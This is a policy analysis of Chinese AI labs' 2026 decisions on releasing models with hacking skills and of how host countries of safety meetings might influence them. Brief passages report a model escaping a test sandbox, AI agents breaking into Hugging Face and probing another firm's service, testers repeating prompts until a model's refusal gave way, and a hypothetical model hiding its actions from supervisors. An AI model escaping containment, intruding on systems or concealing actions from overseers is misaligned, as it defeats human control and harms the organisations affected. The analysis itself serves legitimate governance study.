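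## Release decisions in 2026 and their likely causes

Between August and November 2026, Z.ai held back a model's weights for two weeks, Moonshot and Tencent limited their models' hacking skills, and Alibaba sold its flagship model without publishing the weights.

### Before GLM-5.3

In June, Z.ai released GLM-5.2, the predecessor of the model it later delayed, with open weights. The timing was commercially good. According to the South China Morning Post's *Zhipu AI's stock rockets after Chinese firm makes GLM-5.2 open source*, Anthropic had just suspended access to its two best models on the US government's orders.

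Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that security researchers soon worried that GLM-5.2 made advanced hacking much cheaper, since it cost roughly half as much to run as comparable American models.

In early July the Commerce Ministry called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. The options included barring public release, according to CNAS (2026), an American think tank. RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that officials were considering limits on open-weight models as well as closed ones. Z.ai therefore knew a month before it announced GLM-5.3 that the government might restrict its releases.

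### The two weeks in August

- **14 August.** Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would publish the weights in two weeks, after a safety evaluation. Subscribers to its coding service could use the model at once. Selected security partners got access in controlled environments.
- **17 August.** Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, warned that open-weight models with such hacking skills would probably make the threat much worse. He linked to Z.ai's launch page.
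- **18 August.** The weights were still not on Hugging Face or ModelScope, the two main download sites, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026).
- **26 August.** Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller model with 320 billion parameters, and published its weights the same day under the permissive MIT licence.
- **28 August.** Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 itself, exactly 14 days after the announcement.

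Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all the improvement came from post-training, the training a model gets after learning from its main body of text. The company deliberately trained the model to find security flaws. But it said the model's cyber abilities had improved faster than expected, according to My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*.

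The surprise was in exploitation, where a model has to use a flaw to attack a system.

| Z.ai's own tests | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding flaws in source code | 77.2% | 84.5% |
| ExploitBench: attacking real, hardened software | 24.4% | 54.4% |
| ExploitGym: attacks completed within two hours | 29 | 105 |
| ExploitGym: attacks completed within six hours | 39 | 130 |

The test with the two time limits has 869 tasks, according to Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, so the model still failed most of them. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* shows the best American models well ahead of GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, where Mythos 5 scored 78.0 per cent. But GLM-5.3 scored highest at finding flaws among the models in Z.ai's comparison.

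### What the delay changed

Z.ai's stated aim was to limit the model's potential for attack while keeping its value for defence, according to ChinaZ's *智谱发布 GLM-5.3，自称编程的开源模型*. The company said it had completed two weeks of comprehensive safety assessment, but reports of the release don't include results, names of outside testers, or scores for the model before and after hardening. Without those scores, it is unclear whether Z.ai achieved its aim, or whether the weights it published on 28 August were any safer than the model it had on 14 August.

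The delay may have helped defenders more directly. Before the announcement, Z.ai and Chinese security teams had used its models to find 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, and had made 53 of the flaws public. Ding and Anderson reported that Z.ai warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before it released the weights. The two-week delay gave those organisations some time to make repairs, though probably not enough to fix thousands of flaws.

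Z.ai also replaced the MIT licence it had used for GLM-5.2, which lets people do almost anything with a model. The new licence still allows commercial use, local installation and further training. But an organisation with annual revenue above 10 billion dollars needs a security review before it can offer GLM-5.3 to others as a service, as Z.ai's Li Zixuan explained in IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026).

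This review requirement is an odd way to prevent cyberattacks, because it applies to large cloud companies but not to a criminal with a rented server. It mostly affects companies that could compete with Z.ai by selling access to GLM-5.3, so the clause may protect Z.ai's revenue at least as much as it protects the public.

Z.ai also announced the release date before it had finished evaluating the model and then kept to that date, which makes the evaluation look less like a real test. A bad result might have led to a longer delay, but there is no sign that Z.ai had decided what would count as a bad result. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reported Z.ai's admission that it could not control how people used or modified the model once the weights were public.

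### Whether the scientists caused it

Z.ai's delay fits the IDAIS statement from London quite well. The signatories had asked developers to test for cyber abilities, delay a release where warranted and give verified defenders early access. Z.ai took a version of all three steps less than three months after Tsinghua University published the statement. Z.ai's chief executive, Zhang Peng, had also signed the Beijing red lines, which include cyberattacks.

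The main evidence against this explanation is Z.ai's release of GLM-5.2 in June. The London statement was already public by then, and Zhang had signed the red lines more than two years earlier, yet accounts of the release mention no security delay. If either text had been enough to make Z.ai pause, it should have delayed GLM-5.2, unless the model seemed too weak to need a delay.

Between June and August, security researchers warned about GLM-5.2, the Commerce Ministry summoned Z.ai, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Z.ai's new model was also much better at exploiting flaws. The July meeting could have caused the delay, but the draft export ban can't have, because the ministry published it two months later.

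American companies' example likely also influenced Z.ai's decision to restrict access. Anthropic had already limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations for defensive work, and Z.ai's launch material compared GLM-5.3 directly with American models. But Z.ai's restriction lasted only two weeks, while OpenAI and Anthropic still control access to their most capable hacking models.

Commercial interest is a weaker explanation for the delay. For two weeks, only Z.ai could offer a popular new model, and users had to pay for it, with subscriptions starting at $18 a month. That exclusivity had some value during the launch, but a company that mainly wanted the money would have kept the weights private for longer. A chip shortage doesn't explain the delay either, because the model was finished and publishing the weights would have let other people run it on their own computers.

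The scientists may have influenced the August delay, but the evidence does not show that they did. Z.ai is the only one of the four companies led by a signatory, and its measures resemble the London text. But the measures are not distinctive enough to rule out an American source, and the government's July meeting better explains the timing.

With its next flagship, GLM-5.4, Z.ai again held back the weights for hardening, this time without giving a release date. A delay that lasts until the model passes its tests is closer to what the signatories asked for than a fixed two-week delay. But an open-ended delay also lets Z.ai sell exclusive access for as long as it likes. Without the test results, outsiders can't tell whether the company is delaying for safety or for revenue.

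### Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot had announced no limits on the hacking abilities of its previous flagship, Kimi K3. It published the model's weights in July, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026).

American and British government testers then tried K3 on a simulated company network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps. K3 reached step 17 on average, according to NIST, the American standards agency. GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models averaged 28.5. In ExploitBench's 41 tasks, the most serious outcome is for a model to run its own code on the target. K3 never did this, while the strongest American models did so in 20 tasks on average with their safeguards off. K3 was therefore better at cyberattacks than earlier open-weight models, but well behind the strongest models.

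On 24 October Moonshot introduced K3.1 Pro and said it had reduced the model's offensive abilities. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* reports that the company removed cyber-related data from the model's training text and from the environments in which it practised tasks, while keeping its general coding skills. Moonshot said it did this because it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

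Moonshot supported this with a comparison that Z.ai had not provided. K3.1 Pro scored 81.0 per cent on the company's internal cyber test, against 90.5 per cent for a similar version without the reductions. Nobody has independently checked these figures. Despite the filtering, the weakened model still did better than K3, so a criminal who switched to it in November got a more capable tool than Moonshot had offered in July.

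Moonshot's standard is also permissive. If American companies keep better hacking models private, Moonshot can publish one that is nearly as good without advancing the absolute frontier.

The draft export ban came out eight days before the announcement. Moonshot almost certainly started the work before then, because eight days is too short to filter the data, train a model of this size and compare it with another version. The company may have expected restrictions, since officials had been discussing them with other developers since July. The draft itself may have affected how prominently Moonshot advertised the reductions.

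Moonshot had other reasons to worry about its reputation. K3 had broken out of a British test environment in August. American officials had accused the company of copying Anthropic's model, which it denied, and had suggested restricting Chinese models, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban Chinese AI Models*. If Moonshot wanted foreign users, it had good reason to show that its product was not a hacking tool.

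Withholding the weights would have been awkward for Moonshot. Scientific American reported that the company stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling K3 because it did not have enough computing power. If other companies have the weights, they can serve customers that Moonshot can't. By filtering the data, Moonshot could take a precaution and still publish the weights on 4 November.

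Moonshot's method is the closest match to the scientists' statements. In London, the scientists asked open-weight developers to filter training data, and the 2026 Singapore Consensus recommended the same. But the London request was about biology, and Moonshot reported no cyber threshold, delay or early access for defenders. No one from the company signed any of the first four IDAIS statements or contributed to either edition of the Singapore Consensus. The signatories probably did not influence this decision, although someone at Moonshot could have taken the method from one of the texts.

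### Tencent's Hy4

Tencent released Hy4 on 4 November. According to Sunil and Baptista's *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data*, the company limited the model's security training to defensive work such as finding and fixing flaws. It left out material on building hacking tools, breaking into systems and testing them for weaknesses. Tencent said it did this because advanced cyber and biological abilities could be dangerous and it wanted to train and release models more responsibly.

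Tencent's own security specialists tested Hy4 and found no sign that it posed a higher risk of helping people break into software or get round protections. The company promised to publish the weights later with a report on its safety tests. If the report comes out by the time the weights do, outsiders can judge whether the tests were thorough before they judge the release.

Filtering also hinders defenders, because security teams attack their own systems to find weaknesses. Li Xiaojian, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing offensive material was a good balance between cost and effectiveness but could not eliminate the risk.

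The draft ban had been public for 19 days. Tencent probably needed longer than that to choose its training data, so the ban again explains the announcement better than it explains the work. Tencent had also been embarrassed in October, when researchers said that agents linked to its cloud business had sought information from Alibaba's map service. Tencent replied that it had been using the agents to test other companies' models, that its own models were not responsible and that it had found no deliberate targeting. It promised tighter controls on agents' internet access. Having just made that promise, Tencent would have wanted its next model to look safe.

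The biology tests are harder to explain this way, because neither the draft ban's provisions on malicious code nor the incident with the map service involved biology. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said in Hong Kong that month that models would become able to do real harm, first with their cyber abilities and soon after with their biological ones. The London signatories had predicted the same order in April.

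That makes it only just possible that the signatories influenced Hy4. Yao could have brought the idea of such tests from OpenAI, and the state's own framework had warned about biological weapons since 2024. A reference to the London text in Tencent's promised safety report would change this assessment.

### Alibaba's Qwen4-Max

Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November, the day after the public consultation on the draft export controls closed. Customers can use the model only through Alibaba's own service. The company promised smaller open-weight versions but gave no date, sizes or licence, according to TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released* (2026). The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals* mentions upgraded security measures without describing them.

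Alibaba is not reported to have given a reason for withholding the weights, but its past conduct suggests a commercial one. It had already withheld the weights of Qwen3-Max in September 2025 (The Decoder, *Alibaba launches Qwen3-Max, its largest and most capable AI model to date*). In April 2026 it released three closed models in three days, which Jordamøn (2026), in *The open-source runway*, connected to Alibaba's goal of $100 billion in cloud revenue within five years. Small open models attract developers, who may later pay for the best model and for the computers to run it.

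The exception is Alibaba's announcement in August 2026 that it would open a Max model for the first time. Alibaba may have changed its mind between then and November, and the draft ban is one possible reason. But the draft would give companies automatic licences to publish open-source AI, so it was not a strong reason to close a model. President Xi had also encouraged open source in his July speech (The Wire China, 2026).

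The London signatories are unlikely to have influenced Alibaba's decision to keep weights closed, because the company was already doing so seven months before they met. Closed weights do let Alibaba watch for misuse and shut out attackers, which the signatories wanted for the most capable models, but ordinary commercial interest is enough to explain the decision.

### What companies and scientists have said about the causes

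In the announcements and interviews that journalists reported, no company tied any of these four decisions to an IDAIS meeting, the Singapore Consensus or the International AI Safety Report, and no signatory claimed credit for a decision. The closest thing to a link is a coincidence of dates. On 11 August, AI Safety in China published a summary of the Shanghai forum where Xue Lan and Zhou Bowen had discussed open weights, and Z.ai announced its delay three days later. By then Z.ai had a finished model and presumably a plan for releasing it.

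No company is quoted as blaming the draft ban either. Ding and Anderson described the autumn releases as following the government's proposal, which is correct about the timing, but any further connection is their interpretation. Companies may have good reason not to mention the government in a product launch, so their silence is weak evidence that the ban played no part. They would have less reason to hide the influence of respected Chinese scientists, since acknowledging it would make them look responsible at home and abroad.

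The government's own concerns are also unclear. In DigiChina's *Forum* on Xi's July speech, one contributor could not tell whether the talk of export controls came from concern about AI safety or from fear of losing Chinese technology to foreigners. Webster concluded in August that officials had not seen the open release of GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. If he is right, companies that took precautions over the summer were anticipating the government's concerns more than following its orders.

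There is less evidence that customers or liability influenced the four decisions. No reported lawsuit or lost contract preceded any of them. But foreign users sometimes want the abilities that worry the authorities. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents because American models refused to help. Lawfare listed cybersecurity skill among the reasons for American companies to choose Chinese open-weight models, along with lower prices and the ability to run them on their own computers. A company that removes too many of these abilities may therefore lose customers.

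### The reaction to calls to slow down

Other evidence from the autumn suggests that Chinese developers were unwilling to hold back. NDTV Profit, citing Nikkei Asia, reported that they released 16 models in one month, led by DeepSeek and Xiaomi, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was urging the industry to slow down. One of the engineers behind DeepSeek's V4.1 dismissed Amodei's appeal, because he doubted that advanced AI would stay cheap and openly available if it were left to OpenAI and Anthropic.

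His suspicion is understandable. In February, Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their models on Claude's answers, so the company's appeal for restraint could easily sound like an attempt to stop competitors from catching up. Other Chinese observers also questioned Anthropic's motives.

The 16 releases are weaker evidence against the signatories than they seem, because the London statement did not ask companies to release fewer models. DeepSeek adopted conditions for withholding weights a few weeks after its funding round in October, so one engineer's view of American companies was a poor guide to DeepSeek's policy.

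A company under pressure to answer a competitor's launch has less time for thorough testing. In October 2025, Zhang Peng signed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, and a year later his company was planning a model with three trillion parameters, four times the size of GLM-5.4.

### Delays for lack of chips

Z.ai wanted to release that larger model, GLM-5.5, by the end of 2026, but the release may slip to the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more, and Kimi K4 may not appear until mid-2027. GSMinfo (2026), citing Reuters, gives two causes, neither of which is safety.

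One likely cause is limited access to computing power. Since 19 November, Chinese companies have needed an American licence to rent advanced computing in foreign data centres above the equivalent of 750 Nvidia H100 chips. Moonshot had rented abroad and reportedly gave up a deal worth 150 million dollars to use newer Nvidia chips in Indonesia. Another likely cause is that OpenAI and Anthropic have become better at stopping other companies from training on their models' answers, which is partly why Z.ai's training took longer.

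These delays will be much longer than the two weeks in August and may do more to slow the spread of dangerous abilities. But the companies didn't choose the delays and are trying to get around them. Moonshot is looking for computing power in Europe and has turned to Google's and Meta's models for training data.

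## What middle powers gain by hosting the scientists

Washington can slow a Chinese developer by limiting its access to chips. Middle powers such as Britain, Singapore, Canada and France, which have some influence in AI but far less than the United States or China, have no comparable leverage. But they can bring Chinese scientists, officials and sometimes companies together with foreign ones. If those meetings change what developers do, hosting them is an inexpensive way to influence an industry that these governments can't regulate.

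### What a host controls

A host decides whom to invite, what they discuss, who writes the first draft and who pays. It can also check later whether participants did what they promised. The draft matters a great deal because participants who arrive to find one, as they did in Singapore in 2025, edit it instead of writing their own.

A host country can't make anyone accept its invitation, and Z.ai was the only Chinese company to sign in Seoul. The host also has no say in whether DeepSeek publishes a model's weights or which tests China's internet regulator requires.

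The table shows the closest known contact between each event or project and a Chinese AI company. None of these events or projects is known to have led a Chinese company to run a new test or accept one from outsiders.

| Event or project | Host or organiser | What reached a company |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley summit, November 2023 | Britain | Attendees from Alibaba and Tencent |
| Seoul summit, May 2024 | South Korea and Britain | A commitment by Z.ai |
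| Paris summit, February 2025 | France | Nothing found |
| Singapore conference, April 2025 | Singapore | Nothing found |
| UK–China dialogue, May 2025 | Held in Beijing | Nothing found |
| Singapore conference, May 2026 | Singapore | Contributors from Alibaba, ByteDance, Ant Group and Huawei |
| International AI Safety Report | Britain, with Mila in Quebec | Nothing found |
| IDAIS meetings outside China | Safe AI Forum and partners | One known signatory, from Zhipu (now Z.ai) |
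| IDAIS meetings in China | Safe AI Forum and Chinese partners | Signatories from Zhipu, ByteDance and StepFun |

### Z.ai's signature in Seoul

The Seoul summit is the strongest argument for hosting, because Z.ai, a Chinese frontier developer, made a written promise there in its own name. The host governments also set the Paris summit as the deadline for Z.ai's safety framework.

Z.ai missed the deadline, and it did not provide the thresholds it had promised when it delayed GLM-5.3 or in its November document on open-weight models. The Paris summit was an obvious occasion for the British, South Korean and French governments to ask for them, but they are not known to have done so publicly. Z.ai still benefited from having signed, which set it apart from other Chinese developers when it went public.

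The Seoul text had a wider effect than the signature. The AIIA pledge of December 2024 borrowed some of the text's wording, which brought language from a document by two host governments to DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu. This is probably the furthest any host's influence has spread among Chinese developers. But the hosts had no control over the pledge, which left out the Seoul thresholds.

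### Britain's summit and its talks with Beijing

Britain invited China to the Bletchley summit, where the Chinese government signed a declaration acknowledging that AI could cause catastrophic harm. On the second day, a smaller group of governments and companies, none of them Chinese, agreed that governments should help test advanced models before and after release. Britain had security reasons to keep the group small, but doing so left the Chinese out of the discussion that mattered most for what developers do.

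Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also helps run the secretariat of the International AI Safety Report, which no Chinese company reviewed in 2026. It is unclear whether any were asked to. Inviting Alibaba or DeepSeek to review the report would take Britain almost no effort and would let a company's safety staff see the evidence before publication.

In October 2024, shortly before the British foreign secretary, David Lammy, visited China, Singer (2024) urged him to discuss AI safety there, but within a carefully limited scope. Singer argued that both countries had reason to fear terrorists misusing AI, or systems going rogue and causing mass casualties.

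The two countries held their first government dialogue on AI seven months later, in Beijing on 20 May 2025. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China and the UK Hold a Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the head of the ministry's arms control department co-chaired it with a British Foreign Office director. China also sent officials from its internet regulator, where companies register their models, and from its industry ministry, whose academy CAICT tests them. The British side included officials from AISI's parent department. Both delegations therefore included people suited to discussing testing.

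Their announcement was much more general. They agreed to stay in touch on global AI governance, carry out a United Nations agreement on digital cooperation and help developing countries build up their AI capacity. The Chinese account mentions no company, test or dangerous capability. Britain had published no account when AI Safety in China covered the meeting, so the newsletter could not confirm that the most advanced models were discussed.

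In return, Chinese officials wanted Britain to take a narrower view of national security. A few days before the dialogue, China's ambassador in London, Zheng Zeguang, spoke of the need to test and assess AI risks, but complained that some people in Britain might stretch national security too far. At a wider strategic dialogue in June 2026, the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, asked Britain to treat Chinese companies fairly and keep its security concerns "within reasonable bounds", according to ECNS's *China, UK pledge deeper cooperation at strategic dialogue in Beijing* (2026). A British official who wants safety tests from a Chinese company may therefore be asked for market access.

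It is unclear whether the AI dialogue became a regular event. MLex's *China, UK hold AI dialogue, back closer governance coordination* (2026) describes a meeting in Beijing on Wednesday 20 May 2026, with the same two chairs as the first meeting and nearly the same list of departments. That date was a Wednesday in 2026, and the British chair has a different job title, which suggests a second round. But the two meetings are so similar that the entry could be a misdated record of the first.

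AI has otherwise had a modest place in the relationship. When Keir Starmer met Xi Jinping in January 2026, he brought nearly 60 businesses and cultural organisations. Downing Street's short account, *PM meeting with President Xi Jinping of China* (2026), does not mention AI. At the June dialogue, the British foreign secretary, Yvette Cooper, listed AI as an area for cooperation, along with trade, finance, energy and climate change.

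### Singapore's slower approach

Singapore asked for less than Britain and South Korea had. According to Song and colleagues, it wanted the 2025 conference to show that experts substantially agree on which technical research is worth doing, and to encourage them to do it together. The organisers called the result a "living document", which gave them a reason to invite people back.

Singapore also uses AI safety to lead its region. It chairs the working group on AI governance at ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, and has launched two ASEAN guides to using AI responsibly. It also organised a challenge in which experts tried to make advanced models misbehave in Asian languages and cultural settings. *Strengthening global AI Safety*, by Singaporean officials, lists China among the countries involved, alongside India, Japan and South Korea. The challenge was practical joint testing,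 but a model that passed it could still help someone make a pathogen.

Chinese companies had no contributors at the first conference and four at the second, and no other host has a comparable record of increasing their participation. Singapore has good relations with both Beijing and Washington, and Chinese technology companies do a lot of business there. ByteDance's TikTok, for example, has one of its headquarters in the city. These companies have reasons unrelated to catastrophic risk to accept an invitation from Singapore, but their engineers still hear the discussion of those risks when they attend.

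### France and Canada

Chinese institutions launched CnAISDA at the Paris summit, and the launch helped foreign governments work out whom to talk to. The French organisers were also keen to attract investment, and they gave severe risks less attention than the hosts at Bletchley and Seoul had.

China signed the Paris summit's declaration, but Britain and the United States did not. A British minister wrote in a letter that her government agreed with much of the text but found it lacked practical clarity on global governance (Twycross, 2025). A host can get more countries to sign by asking less of them, and the declaration included no specific actions for Chinese developers to take.

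Canada's contribution depends heavily on Yoshua Bengio's part in the International AI Safety Report, IDAIS and the Singapore Consensus. The Canadian government funds Mila, the Quebec institute he founded, through its national AI strategy. In 2024 it also promised 50 million Canadian dollars for its own safety institute. It is unclear how much public money supports Bengio's work with Chinese scientists.

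Bengio's closest known connection to a Chinese company's policy is through the European code he helped draft, which DeepSeek's risk categories resemble, rather than through anything Canada hosted. European law backs that code, giving it a legal force that a conference invitation doesn't have.

### Private hosts

The Safe AI Forum, which runs IDAIS, can invite a Chinese professor or executive without first settling what the meeting means for diplomatic relations. Participants can also sign wording that their governments would reject. Britain gets some of the prestige from the London meeting, but its government did not choose the guests or write the statement.

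The forum also keeps in touch between meetings. Tsinghua University reported that in March 2026 the forum's chief executive, Fynn Heide, took a delegation to the college that Andrew Yao heads there. The visit came a month before the London meeting, so it may have helped prepare the statement, but the people the delegation visited were already convinced.

More employees of Chinese frontier developers have signed IDAIS statements than Chinese companies have signed on at the government summits. But the employees signed as individuals, most of them in Beijing or Shanghai. Tang Jie of Zhipu, who signed in Venice, is the only one known to have signed outside China. A Chinese co-host and a short journey seem to have mattered more for reaching companies than having a middle power as host.

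### Testing a model without an invitation

Britain can also put pressure on Chinese developers by testing their models. When asked about DeepSeek in February 2025, the science minister, Lord Vallance, told Parliament that AISI tests advanced systems wherever they come from, whether open or closed (Parallel Parliament, *National Security*, 2025). When a company publishes its weights, AISI can download the model without permission.

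AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, was the institute's first public analysis of how far open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking. Testers tried Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. They also had the models attack a simulated company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The two models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For open-weight models from the first nine months of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

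The models' safeguards barely hindered the testing. When V4-Pro refused a task, the testers asked again until it complied. One full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, although V4-Pro did not get as far. The tests covered only hacking, and AISI thinks it slightly underestimated what the open models can do because it did not tune its methods to them.

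AISI then tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI (2026) published the results on 23 July, a week after Moonshot launched the model and four days before the weights were due. K3 completed the entire simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying to write attack code. Moonshot released the weights anyway, under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The firm Frontier Security also reported that K3 had escaped from a test environment that AISI developed, according to Business Standard's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model escapes testing sandbox*.

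The companies' later precautions match these tests better than they match anything that came out of a summit. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 for security work within weeks of the results for GLM-5.2, and in October Moonshot said it had reduced the hacking abilities of K3's successor. Both companies acted on the ability that the testers had measured. But neither is known to have cited the tests, and the Chinese government was worried about the same ability. The timing makes British testing a plausible influence, though one of several.

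AISI can test a closed model only through the company's service, and the company can block its account or change the model partway through testing. K3 had not yet been released for download when the two institutes tested it, and the way Moonshot hosted the model restricted the tests they could run. If more Chinese companies follow Alibaba in withholding the weights of their best models, testers will need the companies' cooperation, and good relations with them will matter more.

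Working with the Americans could damage those relations. The American AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave CAISI the job of looking for backdoors and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' AI systems, according to MeriTalk's *White House Proposes NATO-Style AI Alliance*. A Chinese company could easily see a joint British and American result as an attack by a competitor's government, and might then be less willing to send anyone to a British conference.

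### Is convening leverage?

Supporters of hosting can argue that it helps testers report problems to Chinese developers. Suppose AISI discovers that a Chinese model hides its actions from the people supervising it. If the testers have met the developer's head of safety, they can send that person the details and get a useful reply. If they know nobody there, they can only publish the finding and hope that someone at the company reads it.

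Meetings can also spread methods. Shanghai AI Lab already uses AISI's free testing software, which makes the lab's results easier for British researchers to interpret. A middle power can also keep talking to China when the United States isn't. In May 2025, AI Safety in China suggested that the American dialogue with China might have stalled, and that the British dialogue could help maintain communication between China and the major Western countries.

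Critics can reply that everyone involved gains prestige by doing very little. The host is shown on the news as a leader in AI safety, Beijing looks responsible, and a company gets something to show investors. A government can also point to a successful summit when voters ask why it has not passed a law. Z.ai's missing framework supports this criticism, since the company benefited from signing and no host is known to have penalized it for breaking its promise.

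The critics are right about the results so far, but the hosts are partly at fault for how they behaved after their meetings. A host has leverage only if a company loses something by ignoring it. Before the Paris summit, for example, the British and South Korean governments could have published a list of the 16 original signatories, showing which had produced a framework. A company might have hurried to produce one to avoid being listed without it. Some Chinese companies might have refused the next invitation instead, but little would have been lost if their signatures weren't going to change what they did.

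Hosting and testing would also work better together. AISI could send a developer its results a few weeks before publication and invite the company's engineers to discuss them in Singapore, which they might find easier to visit than London. The company would have specific results to respond to, and outsiders could check its next model to see whether it had responded. The company might still use the time to dispute the findings and leave the model unchanged.

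### Washington's demand to choose

American policy may make this harder. *Washington's Quest for AI Dominance* (Scott, 2025) described allies caught between loyalty to the United States and a wish to make their own decisions about AI. In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, a coalition to secure supplies of chips, minerals and AI models. About two dozen countries had joined by August 2026, including South Korea, which co-hosted the Seoul summit.

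That month Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter to the 35 signatories of a related American statement. According to The Straits Times' *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race with China*, the draft said membership of Pax Silica "cannot be held alongside membership in duplicative initiatives". It did not name China, and Reuters could not establish when the department would send it or whether the wording would change. Outlook India's *US To Tell Partners To Pick Sides In AI Race With China* identified Kazakhstan as the only country known to have joined both Pax Silica and China's new World AI Cooperation Organization.

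The draft would not forbid Singapore or Britain to invite Xue Lan or an engineer from Alibaba, because attending a scientific conference is not membership. But officials in countries that depend on American chips may decide that inviting Chinese companies is not worth the trouble. Washington's position is also hard to predict. Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026) noted that the administration was complaining about Chinese open-weight models while relaxing some limits on selling chips to China.

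In September the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold their own AI dialogue, with the first talks planned for November. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said it could cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Singer had wanted Britain to raise these subjects in 2024. If the talks go well, Britain will matter less as a go-between, but Washington will also find it harder to object when an ally invites Chinese scientists to discuss the same dangers.
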